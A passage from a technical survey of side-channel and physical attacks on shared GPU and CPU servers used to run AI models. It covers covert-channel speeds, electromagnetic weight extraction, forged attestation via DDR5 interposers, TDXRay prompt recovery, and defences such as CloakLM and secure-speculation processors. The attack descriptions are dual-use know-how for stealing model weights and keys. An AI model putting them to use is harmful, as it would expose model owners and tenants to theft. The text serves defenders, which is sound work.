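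These figures include only runs in which the attacker's software could tell where one reply ended and the next began. For the three larger models, that was six of nine runs. The researchers had also set the length of each reply in advance. When they let the model end its own replies, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The method fails if requests come less than about a second apart, or if the server handles two at once, as a busy server would.

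An attacker can also use response length to tell whether a model refused to answer, if its refusals are short. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attacker identified refusals with 95.5% balanced accuracy (random guessing scores 50%). The attack was unreliable against Llama-3.1-8B. It failed against Mistral-7B, which rarely refused and answered most of the forbidden prompts at full length.

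The attacker did no better than chance against vLLM with LMCache, a common pair of serving programs that keeps cached prompt data in host memory. This held in all four configurations tested, including one that handled 48 requests at a time. Song and colleagues suspect that the cache traffic comes in bursts too short, or too small on average, to affect the attacker's reads. In separate tests with artificial traffic, they saw no leak below an average of about 2 GB per second. The SGLang server leaked strongly when it kept part of the weights in host memory, with about 6 GB per second going back to the host. The vLLM and SGLang tests used different machines, so the serving software may not be the only reason for the difference.

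An operator can avoid most of this leak by choosing GPUs with enough memory to hold the whole model. The same choice fixes the PCIe leak under MIG.

### The CPU's cache

On chips that combine a CPU and a GPU, the two may share a cache as well as memory. *SLAC* (2026) describes an attack on Apple's M-series chips in which a program on the CPU monitors a victim on the GPU by running Prime+Probe on the shared system-level cache. The program needs no access to the GPU. In an earlier attack on Intel chips, a program on the built-in GPU monitored the CPU.

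Most cluster GPUs are separate devices with their own L2 cache, so a neighbour on the CPU can't observe them in this way. But manufacturers are joining CPUs and GPUs more closely, and on a combined chip, an attacker with only an ordinary CPU account may be able to observe a tenant who has exclusive use of the GPU. An operator who buys such a chip should find out which caches the CPU and GPU share.

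### How fast a sender could transmit

The next table compares the covert channels between whole GPUs, using the same two assets as before and ignoring errors.

| Channel | What the tenants share | Speed | 50 MB adapter | 63 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache over NVLink | NVLink, with access to each other's GPU memory | 3.95 MB/s | 13 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| Contention on NVLink | An NVLink connection | 70 kbit/s | 1.6 hours | 12 weeks |
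| Host memory | A memory controller | 50 bit/s | 3 months | 320 years |

In tests of the host-memory channel at 20 bit/s, a 512-bit message arrived without errors and three shorter ones had 1% to 2% of their bits wrong. The one test at 50 bit/s had 0.5% of bits wrong, and at 100 bit/s about 9% were wrong. Sending a 256-bit key at 20 bit/s takes 13 seconds. Giving tenants whole GPUs without NVLink between them makes it impractical to send weights through these channels, but a malicious program in the job can still send out a key.

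### Which software remedies work

Restricting performance counters removes one of the two signals that *NVBleed* used. Operators should do it, since few tenants need the counters. But tenants can still measure delays on the link. Song and colleagues ran their attacks with the counters already limited to administrators, using only the timing of their own reads.

**Coarser clocks** fall short because an attacker can add up many small differences (see the first section). In the attack on host memory, a delay of 80 nanoseconds per read becomes 80 microseconds over a thousand reads in a row. To estimate the length of a reply, the attacker only needs to time a period of several seconds, and a clock too coarse for that would be useless to honest tenants.

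**Dividing the links** is more promising. On servers with NVLink switches, NVIDIA's management software can put GPUs into groups and block traffic between the groups. This should stop a tenant from allocating memory on another tenant's GPU over NVLink, and so close the fastest channel in the table. Neither of the NVLink papers shows whether a neighbour could still detect contention inside the switches.

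**Never placing two tenants on one NVLink network** avoids that question. In older machines, this means renting out the whole server. In NVIDIA's newer rack-scale systems, one NVLink network can connect 72 GPUs, so under a strict rule a customer who wants eight would have to take the whole rack. Many operators will divide the network instead. That seems acceptable for ordinary tenants, but a customer whose job uses secret weights has good reason to pay for the whole rack.

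Tenants often cannot check where a provider has placed them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues report NVIDIA's assurance that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. In their account, NVIDIA does not name a provider, and a chip maker cannot guarantee how every cloud company arranges its machines. Jain and colleagues include another tenant's GPU on the same NVLink network in their list of attackers. A customer should ask the provider and get the answer in the contract.

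None of these measures affects the leak through host memory, which needs its own fix. Song and colleagues tested two.

The better option is to put each tenant's GPUs and host memory on a different CPU socket, because each socket has its own memory controller. A victim lengthened the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller, but by only 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones. The operator needs no new hardware on a two-socket server, only a scheduler that knows which GPU belongs to which socket. This placement also gives each tenant a separate L3 cache, but it limits a two-socket server to two mutually distrusting tenants, even if the server has eight GPUs.

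In the second fix, the victim keeps touching extra pages so that its memory use always looks the same. With 256 MB of padding, even an attacker who had retrained against the defence did no better than chance at telling a small region from a large one. But the padding uses memory bandwidth, and nobody has measured how much it slows a real server. It also doesn't fully hide changes in the rate of traffic.

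Turning off the IOMMU would also remove the signal, but the IOMMU stops one tenant's device from reading another tenant's memory directly. On a shared server, that access would be far worse than a channel of 20 bits per second.

### Power and electromagnetic leaks

A GPU's power draw and the radio waves it gives off depend slightly on the numbers it multiplies. An attacker who can measure them may recover the model's weights, which none of the timing attacks above can do.

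*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that infers a neural network's weights on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, using a probe held directly over the chip. The attacker must know the network's inputs. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker calculates how much energy the multiplications with those inputs should use, then compares the predictions with the measurements. The value whose predictions fit best is probably the right one. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can try them all.

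Two refinements made the attack more efficient. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and the team modelled the energy of the whole group, whereas earlier work had modelled one thread. The team also took several measurements of each weight from one run, because a network multiplies the same weight by many inputs. The attack worked on Tensor Cores, which large models use for most of their arithmetic and which earlier attacks of this kind had not targeted.

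Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need all the weights. If a company has fine-tuned a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to make a small adapter, the attacker has to measure only the adapter. That leaves far fewer weights to measure, but still a lot. A 50 MB adapter with 16-bit weights has 25 million of them, while the network in the close-range test had two layers with 32 small filters each.

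The team also measured radiation from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, through glass from 100 cm away while the card ran a language model. They found that the radiation still leaked information, but they describe this part of the work as exploratory.

The results only partly carry over to data centres. Server GPUs also have Tensor Cores, and the physics is the same. But the Jetson's silicon is exposed, and only eight of its compute units are active. A server GPU has over a hundred, covered by a heat sink or cold plate, inside a metal case next to other GPUs that are also radiating. A busy server also mixes many customers' requests, so the attacker would know only some of the inputs. These differences should make the measurements much noisier, though an attacker with months of access could average out much of the noise.

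Another tenant cannot carry out this attack by renting a GPU, because it requires a person or a hidden receiver near the machine. For a company that serves a secret adapter from a rented building, the threat comes from the provider's technicians and anyone else who can enter the server room.

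## Encrypting and attesting the machine

A company that rents servers normally has to trust the provider's administrators, who can read the model's weights and their decryption key in host memory. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust by having the processor encrypt a workload's memory and prove to a remote party what code is running.

The protected workload is usually an entire virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a matching mode, so the protection can cover both the CPU and the GPU.

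### How the weights reach the GPU

The owner stores the weights encrypted and keeps the key on a separate key server. Loading the model with TDX and an H100 takes roughly five steps.

1. Measured start-up. Before any software in the VM runs, the component that loads it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the software changes. Later software can add to the record of hashes but cannot erase it. The GPU measures its own firmware.
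2. Attestation. The VM creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and requests a signed report from the processor. The report contains the hashes, the firmware versions and a fingerprint of the VM's public key. The GPU signs a separate report. The key server checks that the signatures lead back to Intel and NVIDIA, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
3. Key release. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weight key with the VM's public key and sends it. Only that VM can decrypt it.
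4. Encrypted transfer. The VM decrypts the weights in its private memory, which the GPU can't read. The driver encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts them in ordinary memory, where the GPU collects them.
5. Protected GPU memory. The GPU decrypts the weights into a closed-off region of its own memory and computes with them there.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that TDX gives each confidential VM its own temporary memory key. A hypervisor that tries to read the VM's private memory gets a fixed pattern instead of the data. On the H100, according to ACM Queue, confidential mode also stops the hypervisor from reading GPU memory and disables all performance counters. A developer mode uses the same software but leaves the protections off, so the key server must refuse any GPU whose report shows that mode.

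The weights in GPU memory are not encrypted. Jain and colleagues say decrypting them on every read would slow the model too much, so the GPU only controls who may read them. On server GPUs, this memory is in the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to probe than a memory module in a socket.

Attestation covers only what the system measures. A host normally gives each VM a set of tables describing its hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the VM's kernel runs. An attack called BadAML uses such programs to read and write the VM's private memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at Ritual, which builds on this technology, reports that Google Cloud published no signed reference values for the tables. A customer there could check the firmware's hash and still miss the attack.

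The protection also depends on a growing amount of vendor code. Version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module, the software between the host and the VM, has 34,862 more lines than version 1.0, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). In August 2026, Intel disclosed flaws in the module and microcode. *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026), from the blockchain group Flashbots, lists the versions that fix them. A key server should therefore reject reports from machines running older versions, even when every hash is correct.

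### Which attackers remain

| Attacker | What confidential computing prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator or hostile hypervisor | Reading the key or weights in memory | Timing the job, and choosing what runs beside it |
| Another tenant on the server | Reading the job's memory after breaking into the hypervisor | Timing shared caches and links |
| Someone tapping the link between CPU and GPU | Reading the weights in transit | Seeing when data moves, and how much |
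| Malicious program inside the job | Nothing, if the approved software contains it | Reading the weights and sending them through a covert channel |
| Someone with physical access to the server | Reading ordinary memory modules directly | Probes on the memory bus, and electromagnetic measurements |

Encryption and attestation restrict the administrator and the hypervisor most. They give good protection against a curious employee, who would now need a new flaw or a difficult attack to read memory that used to be open. They don't catch a poisoned library in the approved software, because its hash is the one the key server accepts.

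Some attacks by the host still read memory directly. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP that needs no probe and uses the motherboard firmware, which the cloud provider controls. The firmware should make two calls that lock the settings for routing memory traffic. A malicious version skips them, which lets the host read a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation reports.

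The protection also works only on supported hardware. Jain and colleagues note that it covers the link between CPU and GPU and the NVLink connections within one group, but not InfiniBand or Ethernet between racks. A model spread over several racks needs separate encryption on those links, and one machine without confidential mode exposes the part of the model it holds. Jain and colleagues put the added latency at about 10% to 20%, and say that most models run without this protection.

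### Probes on the memory bus

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the value but can see when it repeats. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier design for desktop chips avoided this but could protect only 512 MB, while the server design extends to 1 TB.

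Three attacks in 2025 exploited memory encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. All three break SGX, an older Intel system that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM. Battering RAM also breaks SEV-SNP, and TEE.fail breaks both kinds of confidential VM.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
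| Method | Redirects the processor's reads and writes | Records encrypted traffic | Records encrypted traffic |
| Protection broken | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |

Battering RAM, which KU Leuven researchers worked on, uses a board that behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025). The Ritual essay gives a time of 15 minutes for TEE.fail, while the report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, which a cloud operator already does.

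TEE.fail steals the key that a processor uses to sign its attestation reports. Intel's signing code repeatedly looks up values in a table, and each lookup depends on a few bits of the secret key. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of every table entry and matched it against the ciphertext of each value the code used, which revealed the key from a single signing operation. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they also recovered keys from OpenSSL's constant-time signing code inside a confidential VM. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this attack, because the ciphertext depends on the data itself.

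Weights may leak in the same way. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext. Intel and AMD have since made it harder for a hypervisor to see ciphertext, but a probe on the bus bypasses those measures.

For an owner of weights, the forged reports are worse than the probe. A thief can buy a server, extract its signing key, and forge a report that the approved software is running on it. Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed both the Intel and NVIDIA checks while running the workload unprotected. A key server that accepts any genuine Intel processor with any genuine NVIDIA GPU would then send the thief the weight key. The thief still needs the encrypted weights and a network path to the key server, but never has to enter the victim's data centre.

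The key server can prevent this by accepting only processors on a list. An organisation with its own cluster can record each processor's identity when it installs the machine. A cloud customer needs the provider to confirm which machines belong to the provider, and the Ritual essay says that Google's TDX reports did not include this confirmation. Google publishes its firmware, so someone could run it on a machine at home and produce a report that looks the same. Microsoft's reports identify a machine as part of Azure. Intel has published a standard format for this confirmation, Platform Ownership Endorsement, but the tools for it had not shipped when the essay appeared.

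Neither CPU vendor plans to repair the flaw on existing chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine. AMD excludes physical attacks from the SEV-SNP threat model. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), it said it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail, and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* it said the same about Battering RAM. AMD did release firmware updates in December 2025 against a different physical attack, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* puts that attack outside the threat model too.

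The exclusion is reasonable for an operator that guards its own building, but much less satisfactory for a customer who chose confidential computing because they didn't trust the people inside. Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### CloakLM: scrambling the weights in GPU memory

The weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory, so an attacker who gets past the access controls can copy them. Serving software makes the copy easy to use, because it stores each layer in one continuous block and loads the layers in order. Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to remove that order. It is about 300 lines of code in PyTorch and vLLM, and works on GPUs with or without confidential mode.

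CloakLM does three things.

- It fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone who is copying GPU memory over the same link.
- It loads the layers in random order, so the sequence of transfers no longer matches the structure of the model.
- It scatters the model's 2 MB memory pages at random across the GPU's physical memory, and can reshuffle them while the model runs. The GPU's page tables keep track of them, so the program sees no difference.

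The team copied GPU memory using the TunnelS method and tried to put the pages back in order, testing each arrangement against a known correct output. They reconstructed 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reconstruct even 64 MB in that time with it. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ ways.

That number overstates the protection because it assumes the attacker tries every order, which is the slowest possible attack. CloakLM moves the weights without changing them, so if the victim fine-tuned a public model, the attacker could probably place each page by comparing it with the public version. The threat model excludes attackers who can read the map from virtual to physical addresses. But GPUs normally keep their page tables in GPU memory, so a complete copy of that memory may well include the map. Jain and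 colleagues tested neither possibility.

The evidence that shuffling protects against PCIe snooping is weaker. No snooping hardware was available, so the experiment replayed transfers recorded in software. The target was a small image classifier, and shuffling reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing.

The meaningless traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes. It also added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds to that of one with 30 billion. The slower copying matters little for a model that stays in memory for weeks, since even 1 TB would take under three hours at that speed.

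Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown between shuffles, but each shuffle takes about 1.6 seconds on one GPU. They call the overhead negligible if the GPU reshuffles every 1,000 steps (one chart says 1,500). If a step takes 20 milliseconds, though, shuffling would add 5% to 8% to the running time. An operator can avoid this by shuffling only at start-up, which gives less protection against an attacker who keeps watching.

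CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy, so it can't replace confidential computing. It also leaves timing attacks out of scope. It aims to make theft harder, and the tests indicate that it does so against an attacker who uses the published methods.

### Timing an encrypted machine

Encryption changes what an observer can read in memory, but the program still uses the same addresses in the same order and takes as long as before. The host can measure both the memory accesses and the timing closely, because it schedules the VM and manages its memory.

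The TDXRay attack uses those powers to recover what users type into a language model inside a TDX machine.

1. The host blocks access to the pages of memory that it wants to watch.
2. When the VM touches one, the processor stops the VM and tells the host which page it needs.
3. The host checks which cache lines the VM has used, unblocks the page and lets the VM continue.

The attack targets the tokenizer, which splits a prompt into pieces and looks each one up in a table. The lookups depend on the text, so the sequence of addresses reveals the prompt. From a single recording, Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The tokenizer runs on the CPU, so GPU protection doesn't help. All three generations of Intel server processors they tested were vulnerable.

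TDXRay also recovered an encryption key from a version of AES that uses lookup tables. That test is more relevant to weights, because the program that loads a model decrypts it inside the same kind of VM. If that program used table-based AES, the host could steal the key. The owner should check that the program uses the AES instructions built into modern processors, which avoid the tables.

Intel's threat model for TDX excludes microarchitectural side channels, though Intel has added some defenses. TDX includes a measure to stop the host from running a VM one instruction at a time, for example, but researchers have bypassed it. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that software inside the VM can mitigate the attack by following Intel's guidance. AMD's own *TDXRay* (2026) describes the techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and recommends constant-time algorithms. In *SNPeek* (2026),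 a reply to similar research on its own processors, AMD adds that Zen 5 hides ciphertext and performance counters from the host.

Software can fix the demonstrated leak, as the vendors say. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for every input, and it handles Llama 3.2's full vocabulary with an acceptable slowdown. But serving teams would have to write every program that handles a prompt this way, and few do. Protecting only the weights is easier. Dense matrix multiplication reads the weights in a fixed order, so the code that most needs checking is the small part that handles the key.

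NVIDIA makes a stronger claim about GPUs, stating in its documentation that MIG, used with confidential computing, provides a protected environment that mitigates cache side channels. The memory barriers in *Behind Bars* are evidence against that claim, since they cross the divided cache on the same H100 hardware. Gu and colleagues could not test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA's drivers for confidential computing, released for one GPU in February 2024 and for several in February 2025, did not support MIG when they wrote their paper, which covers events up to October 2025. Their attack times one special type of read instruction and doesn't use performance counters, so disabling the counters would not stop it.

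NVIDIA's plans for supporting several confidential tenants on one GPU are unclear. A user on its developer forum pointed out, in *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, that an early white paper listed this as a use case and that a newer one appears to omit it. An operator should ask NVIDIA for a supported driver before planning to share GPUs this way. Without one, each confidential job needs at least one whole GPU.

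## What new processors would have to provide

Encryption doesn't change how long a program takes, and a fence or mask protects only the code that contains it. So researchers have proposed processors that would prevent these leaks in hardware. A Spectre attack reads a secret transiently, uses it to change some hidden state, and then measures the change, and a chip could stop it at any of these steps. Most of the designs and figures below come from the survey in Randal's *Transient execution vulnerabilities in the security context of server hardware* (2023).

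### Hiding changes to the cache

InvisiSpec, a design by Yan and colleagues, adds a small separate cache for data that the processor reads speculatively. The data moves into the ordinary cache only if the processor guessed right. Otherwise the processor discards it, and an attacker who times the ordinary cache should find no trace of it.

InvisiSpec protects only the cache, so a secret can still leak through the TLB or through competition for arithmetic units. Even its cache protection is incomplete. Behnia and colleagues, and separately Fustos and colleagues, showed that holding back the cache update changes the timing of later instructions, which lets an attacker infer the secret. A later design, GhostMinion, was meant to fix this, but Yang and colleagues found a Spectre variant that bypasses it. Given these failures, hiding cache changes is a poor basis for deciding to share a machine,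 however little it slows programs down.

### Delaying the use of the secret

NDA lets the processor read data speculatively but doesn't pass the data to later instructions until the guess is settled. In the bounds-check example, the secret would reach `x`, but the next line couldn't use it to choose an address. This protects against more than cache timing, because the secret never reaches an instruction that could reveal it. However, NDA slowed programs by as much as 45%, partly because it delays many instructions that could not leak anything.

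Speculative Taint Tracking (STT) delays fewer instructions. The processor marks data it has read speculatively and anything it calculates from that data. An addition can use marked data immediately, but a read whose address depends on marked data has to wait. The designers have to identify every kind of instruction that can reveal data, and later researchers found they had missed some, including speculative writes.

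The STT paper reported a slowdown of 14.5%, but Loughlin and colleagues later measured up to 44.5%. SpecTerminator, a more recent design, had a reported slowdown of 6%, but Ghaniyoun measured 25% in an independent evaluation and found that the implementation did not block TLB requests as the design intended.

Figures like these often come from simulators. Randal worked with engineers on gem5, one of the most popular simulators, and found that it inaccurately models branch prediction and memory reads, the parts that matter most here. *Realizing Effective Microarchitectures for In-Core Secure Speculation Schemes* (2025) also calls for more thorough evaluation. An operator should treat a slowdown that only the design's developers have measured as a lower limit.

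### Hardware-software contracts

A hardware-software contract specifies what a chip may leak. Programmers can prove their software safe against the contract without knowing how the chip works inside. Guarnieri and colleagues developed the idea to compare secure-speculation designs.

The contract lists the events that an attacker may observe, such as the direction of each branch and the address of each read. Let $T(p,s)$ be the list of those events when program $p$ runs with secret $s$, and let $M(p,s)$ be everything an attacker can actually measure on the chip. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of secrets $s$ and $s'$,

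$$T(p,s) = T(p,s') \;\Rightarrow\; M(p,s) = M(p,s')$$

The programmer has to prove that the lists are equal for all secrets, and the chip maker has to guarantee that the measurements are equal whenever the lists are.

This example adapts one from *PROSPECT* (Daniel, Bognar and colleagues, 2023). An array fills addresses 0 to 15, a secret number is at address 16, and a table starts at address 17. A client sends `i = 16`.

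```c
if (i < 16) {
    x = memory[i];
    y = memory[17 + 64 * x];
}
```

Suppose the secret is either 3 or 7. A strict contract lets the chip leak only what the program does when every guess the chip makes is right. The check fails for both numbers, so the chip may leak only one event, "branch not taken", whichever number is the secret, and the program is safe under this contract as written.

A weaker contract also lets the chip leak what it does after a wrong guess. The list now includes a read from address 16, followed by a read from address 209 if the secret is 3 or 465 if it is 7. Because the two secrets produce different lists, the proof fails and the programmer has to change the code. Masking the index turns 16 into 0, so the reads after a wrong guess depend only on public data and the lists match again.

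STT makes this program safe without a mask, because it delays the second read. But STT marks only data that the processor read speculatively, so it doesn't protect a program that has already loaded its secret into `x` in normal execution. If the processor then mispredicts a jump and lands on the last line, the read from address 209 or 465 goes ahead. A program that decrypts weights has this problem, since it has to load the key.

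Contracts are still mostly a research topic. *Architectural Contracts for Safe Speculation* (Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues, 2023) proposes making them part of the architecture. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) is about deriving them for existing open designs based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use to build a processor.

### ProSpeCT: protecting secrets in use

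Daniel and colleagues designed ProSpeCT for programs that compute on secrets. They say that none of the hardware defences in Guarnieri's comparison could protect ordinary constant-time code without turning off speculation completely.

ProSpeCT requires the programmer to label the memory that holds secrets and to follow the usual constant-time rules. The program may write a secret to unlabelled memory only if the programmer intends to release it, as with encrypted output.

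The processor then carries the label along with the data. While speculating, it blocks any instruction that would reveal a labelled value. In the example with the mispredicted jump, `x` is labelled, so the read from the table never happens. The processor also trains its predictors only on public data.

A processor sometimes has to discard even a correct prediction. Suppose it predicts that a secret value will be 0 and continues on that assumption. If it rolled back only when the prediction was wrong, an attacker could tell from the delay whether the secret was 0. ProSpeCT therefore rolls back whether or not the prediction was correct.

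Daniel and colleagues proved that a program that follows these rules does not leak its secrets through speculation on a processor that matches their model. The proof covers all Spectre attacks known in 2023 and a related attack that feeds false values to the victim. It does not cover Meltdown, which they expect chip makers to fix separately. On their RISC-V prototype, correctly labelled constant-time programs ran as fast as before, and they describe the extra circuitry as reasonable.

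The zero slowdown applies to programs that seldom make the processor wait. Labelling all of a large program's memory as secret could slow it down considerably. A program that decrypts weights should be a good fit, because it can label just the key and the weights, and its core routine is usually constant-time already, though this is an inference the paper didn't test. A tokenizer that looks up a customer's words in a table breaks the constant-time rules and would still leak.

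### Resetting the core with one instruction

Operating systems that use time protection can clear a core's hidden state only with the instructions the chip provides. On the Intel chip described earlier, those instructions did not clear all of it. Wistoff and colleagues proposed a RISC-V instruction, fence.t, that flushes this state when the core switches between security domains. They worked with Ariane, an open-source processor core.

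If fence.t clears everything inside the core, the next tenant starts from the same state whatever the last one did. Randal points out that fence.t doesn't stop attacks within one domain, such as those that make a kernel mistrain itself. Like any method of clearing, it also can't separate tenants that run at the same time.

The fence.t instruction should slow programs very little, because the kernel runs it only when it switches tenants. Switches took little time in the Intel tests of time protection, and a dedicated instruction should be at least as fast, though this is an inference. For a shared cluster, fence.t is probably the most worthwhile of these proposals, because it needs no changes to tenants' programs and doesn't slow them between switches.

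### Randal's case for removing speculation

Randal argues that servers could do without speculation, at least in part. Removing it would stop every Spectre attack, including those nobody has found yet. She complains that other researchers dismiss the idea as too slow without measuring the slowdown.

Her main argument is that a busy server needs speculation less than a laptop does, because when one thread is waiting for a branch, the core can work on another. She cites simulations from 2003 by Swanson and colleagues, in which speculation quadrupled a core's performance with one thread but improved it by only 24% with eight and not at all with 16. That is good evidence for chips with many threads per core, but the usual x86 server core runs only two.

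She also cites research on serverless computing, where a server runs many small, unrelated programs briefly. These programs ran 31% to 114% slower than usual because the caches and predictors had no time to adapt. This shows that speculation helps such programs less than standard benchmarks suggest. But cold caches would slow a non-speculative processor too, so the figures don't show that such a processor would do better. They are also less relevant to a training job that runs for weeks.

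Randal removed branch prediction from BOOM, an open-source RISC-V core, and the modified core was 40% slower on average on a standard set of benchmarks. In *BasicBlocker* (2021), Thoma, Feldtkeller and colleagues changed the instruction set so that the compiler specifies for the processor in advance where each block of instructions ends. Their non-speculative core was 26% slower than the speculative version.

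On one benchmark, a larger version of Randal's non-speculative core came within 13% of the standard BOOM, a small speculative core. But a mid-sized BOOM was 37% faster than her largest core in the same test, so a manufacturer with room for a bigger core would gain more by keeping speculation.

She replies that existing defences are slow too. Large cloud providers told her privately that turning on every known defence cuts performance by about 50%, so a non-speculative chip would be no slower. But she also reports that providers leave many of those defences off because they are too expensive. These providers lose much less than 50% today, and would need about 1.7 times as many cores to make up for a 40% slowdown. The performance objection therefore holds for general-purpose servers.

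Randal doesn't recommend non-speculative cores for most servers either. She prefers selective speculation, in which a program can turn speculation off for its most sensitive code. Her proposed RISC-V extension adds 18 instructions, each a non-speculative version of an existing read or jump. In her prototypes, programs slowed down roughly in proportion to how much they used non-speculative branches. A program that loads weights could use these instructions while it handles the key and run at full speed the rest of the time.

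The objection is also weaker for a server that mostly feeds GPUs. If the GPUs are the bottleneck, a host processor that is 40% slower may hardly delay the job. Randal did not test machine-learning servers, so an operator would have to measure the delay.

Removing speculation would not stop ordinary cache-timing attacks. Meltdown can also affect a chip that doesn't speculate, if the chip executes instructions out of order. Software can also reintroduce speculation. Some processors, such as NVIDIA's Denver, use software to translate programs into internal instructions as the programs run, and Rokicki showed that such designs are vulnerable to Spectre because the translation software itself speculates.

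### Spectre on RISC-V chips

Many of these proposals use RISC-V because researchers can change an open design. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026), by Gerlach, Bognar and colleagues, shows that all the commercial RISC-V processors that execute instructions out of order (SiFive's P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920) are vulnerable to Spectre. People had previously thought the RISC-V chips on sale were too simple to be vulnerable.

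The attacks cover all the major Spectre variants, including v1, v2, v4 and the one that uses returns. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), the team read arbitrary Linux kernel memory on the C910 at 338 bytes per second. That is about 60 times the speed of TONTOU on AMD's Zen 2. Searching 1 MB of memory for a key would take about 50 minutes, and 1 GB about a month.

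Software defences from x86 and Arm do not transfer directly to RISC-V. RISC-V has no dedicated instruction for stopping speculation, so a compiler cannot insert an equivalent of Intel's LFENCE. RISC-V chips also vary widely, and software has no standard way to find out how a given chip behaves.

Some existing instructions can serve as temporary defences. Gerlach (2026), in *[PATCH] riscv, bpf*, a message to Linux developers, reports that an instruction called fence.i (unrelated to fence.t) stopped Spectre v1 on the processors the team tested. It works because these chips finish all earlier work before continuing, which the RISC-V standard does not require. It also empties the instruction cache, which slows programs significantly. Gerlach therefore wants Linux to choose defences for each chip.

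The team also found vulnerable code in the Linux kernel and contributed patches, several of which the developers have accepted. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, has set up a group to define proper speculation barriers, but chips already on sale will not gain any new instruction the group defines.

Simpler RISC-V chips avoid Spectre but not timing attacks in general. Gerlach says SiFive's U74, which executes instructions in order, is not vulnerable to Spectre. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) tested the U74, SiFive's U54 and T-Head's C910 for ordinary cache-timing leaks. It found 65.9% of the leaks in the benchmark on all three chips, and only 6.8% were absent from all three. An operator who buys RISC-V servers needs the same checks as for any other processor, and will have fewer ready-made defences to turn on.

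### What GPUs would need

None of these CPU designs would close the known leaks between tenants of a GPU, because those leaks come from contention for shared hardware and don't involve speculative execution. The fix is to give each tenant a separate part of that hardware. The next table lists what this would mean for the leaks across MIG instances. Everything in the last column is inferred, because only NVIDIA can build these changes and measure their effect.

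| Leak across MIG | Change | Where the idea comes from | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | Divide it between instances | Proposed by Zhang and colleagues | Small, since ordinary programs rarely reach it |
| Page-migration counters | Divide them between instances | Proposed by Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Each tenant has fewer counters |
| Memory barriers | Keep each barrier's effects inside its own instance | Inference from the findings of Gu and colleagues | More complex circuitry |
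| Link to the host | Guarantee each instance a fixed share | Proposed by Miao and colleagues | Unused bandwidth goes to waste |

The counters would be easy to divide in principle. The GH200 has eight sets, and MIG allows up to seven instances, so each instance could have its own set. A tenant who reads many regions of CPU memory would then lose counts more often, and some pages would move to the GPU later than they do now.

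Barriers are a harder case, because the GPU also uses them to coordinate with the CPU and with other GPUs. Two MIG instances normally share no GPU memory, so there is no obvious reason for a barrier in one to disturb the other's cache. It does, but NVIDIA doesn't publish enough about the hardware for outsiders to know why.

NVIDIA says its newer GPUs already isolate the TLB and MIG instances better. Such statements would be much more useful to a buyer if a contract listed every structure that two instances share and specified whether one tenant's activity can affect another's timing there. The driver would need a similar list, because new chips alone would not remove the driver delays that PAGE404 measured.

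### Why vendors have adopted so little

Chip makers fix leaks in hardware when the repair has little effect on speed, as it did for Meltdown. Designs that defend against Spectre slow every program by between a few percent and nearly half, and most customers would lose that speed for protection they don't think they need. If only one vendor adopted such a design, its chips would also score below its competitors' on ordinary benchmarks.

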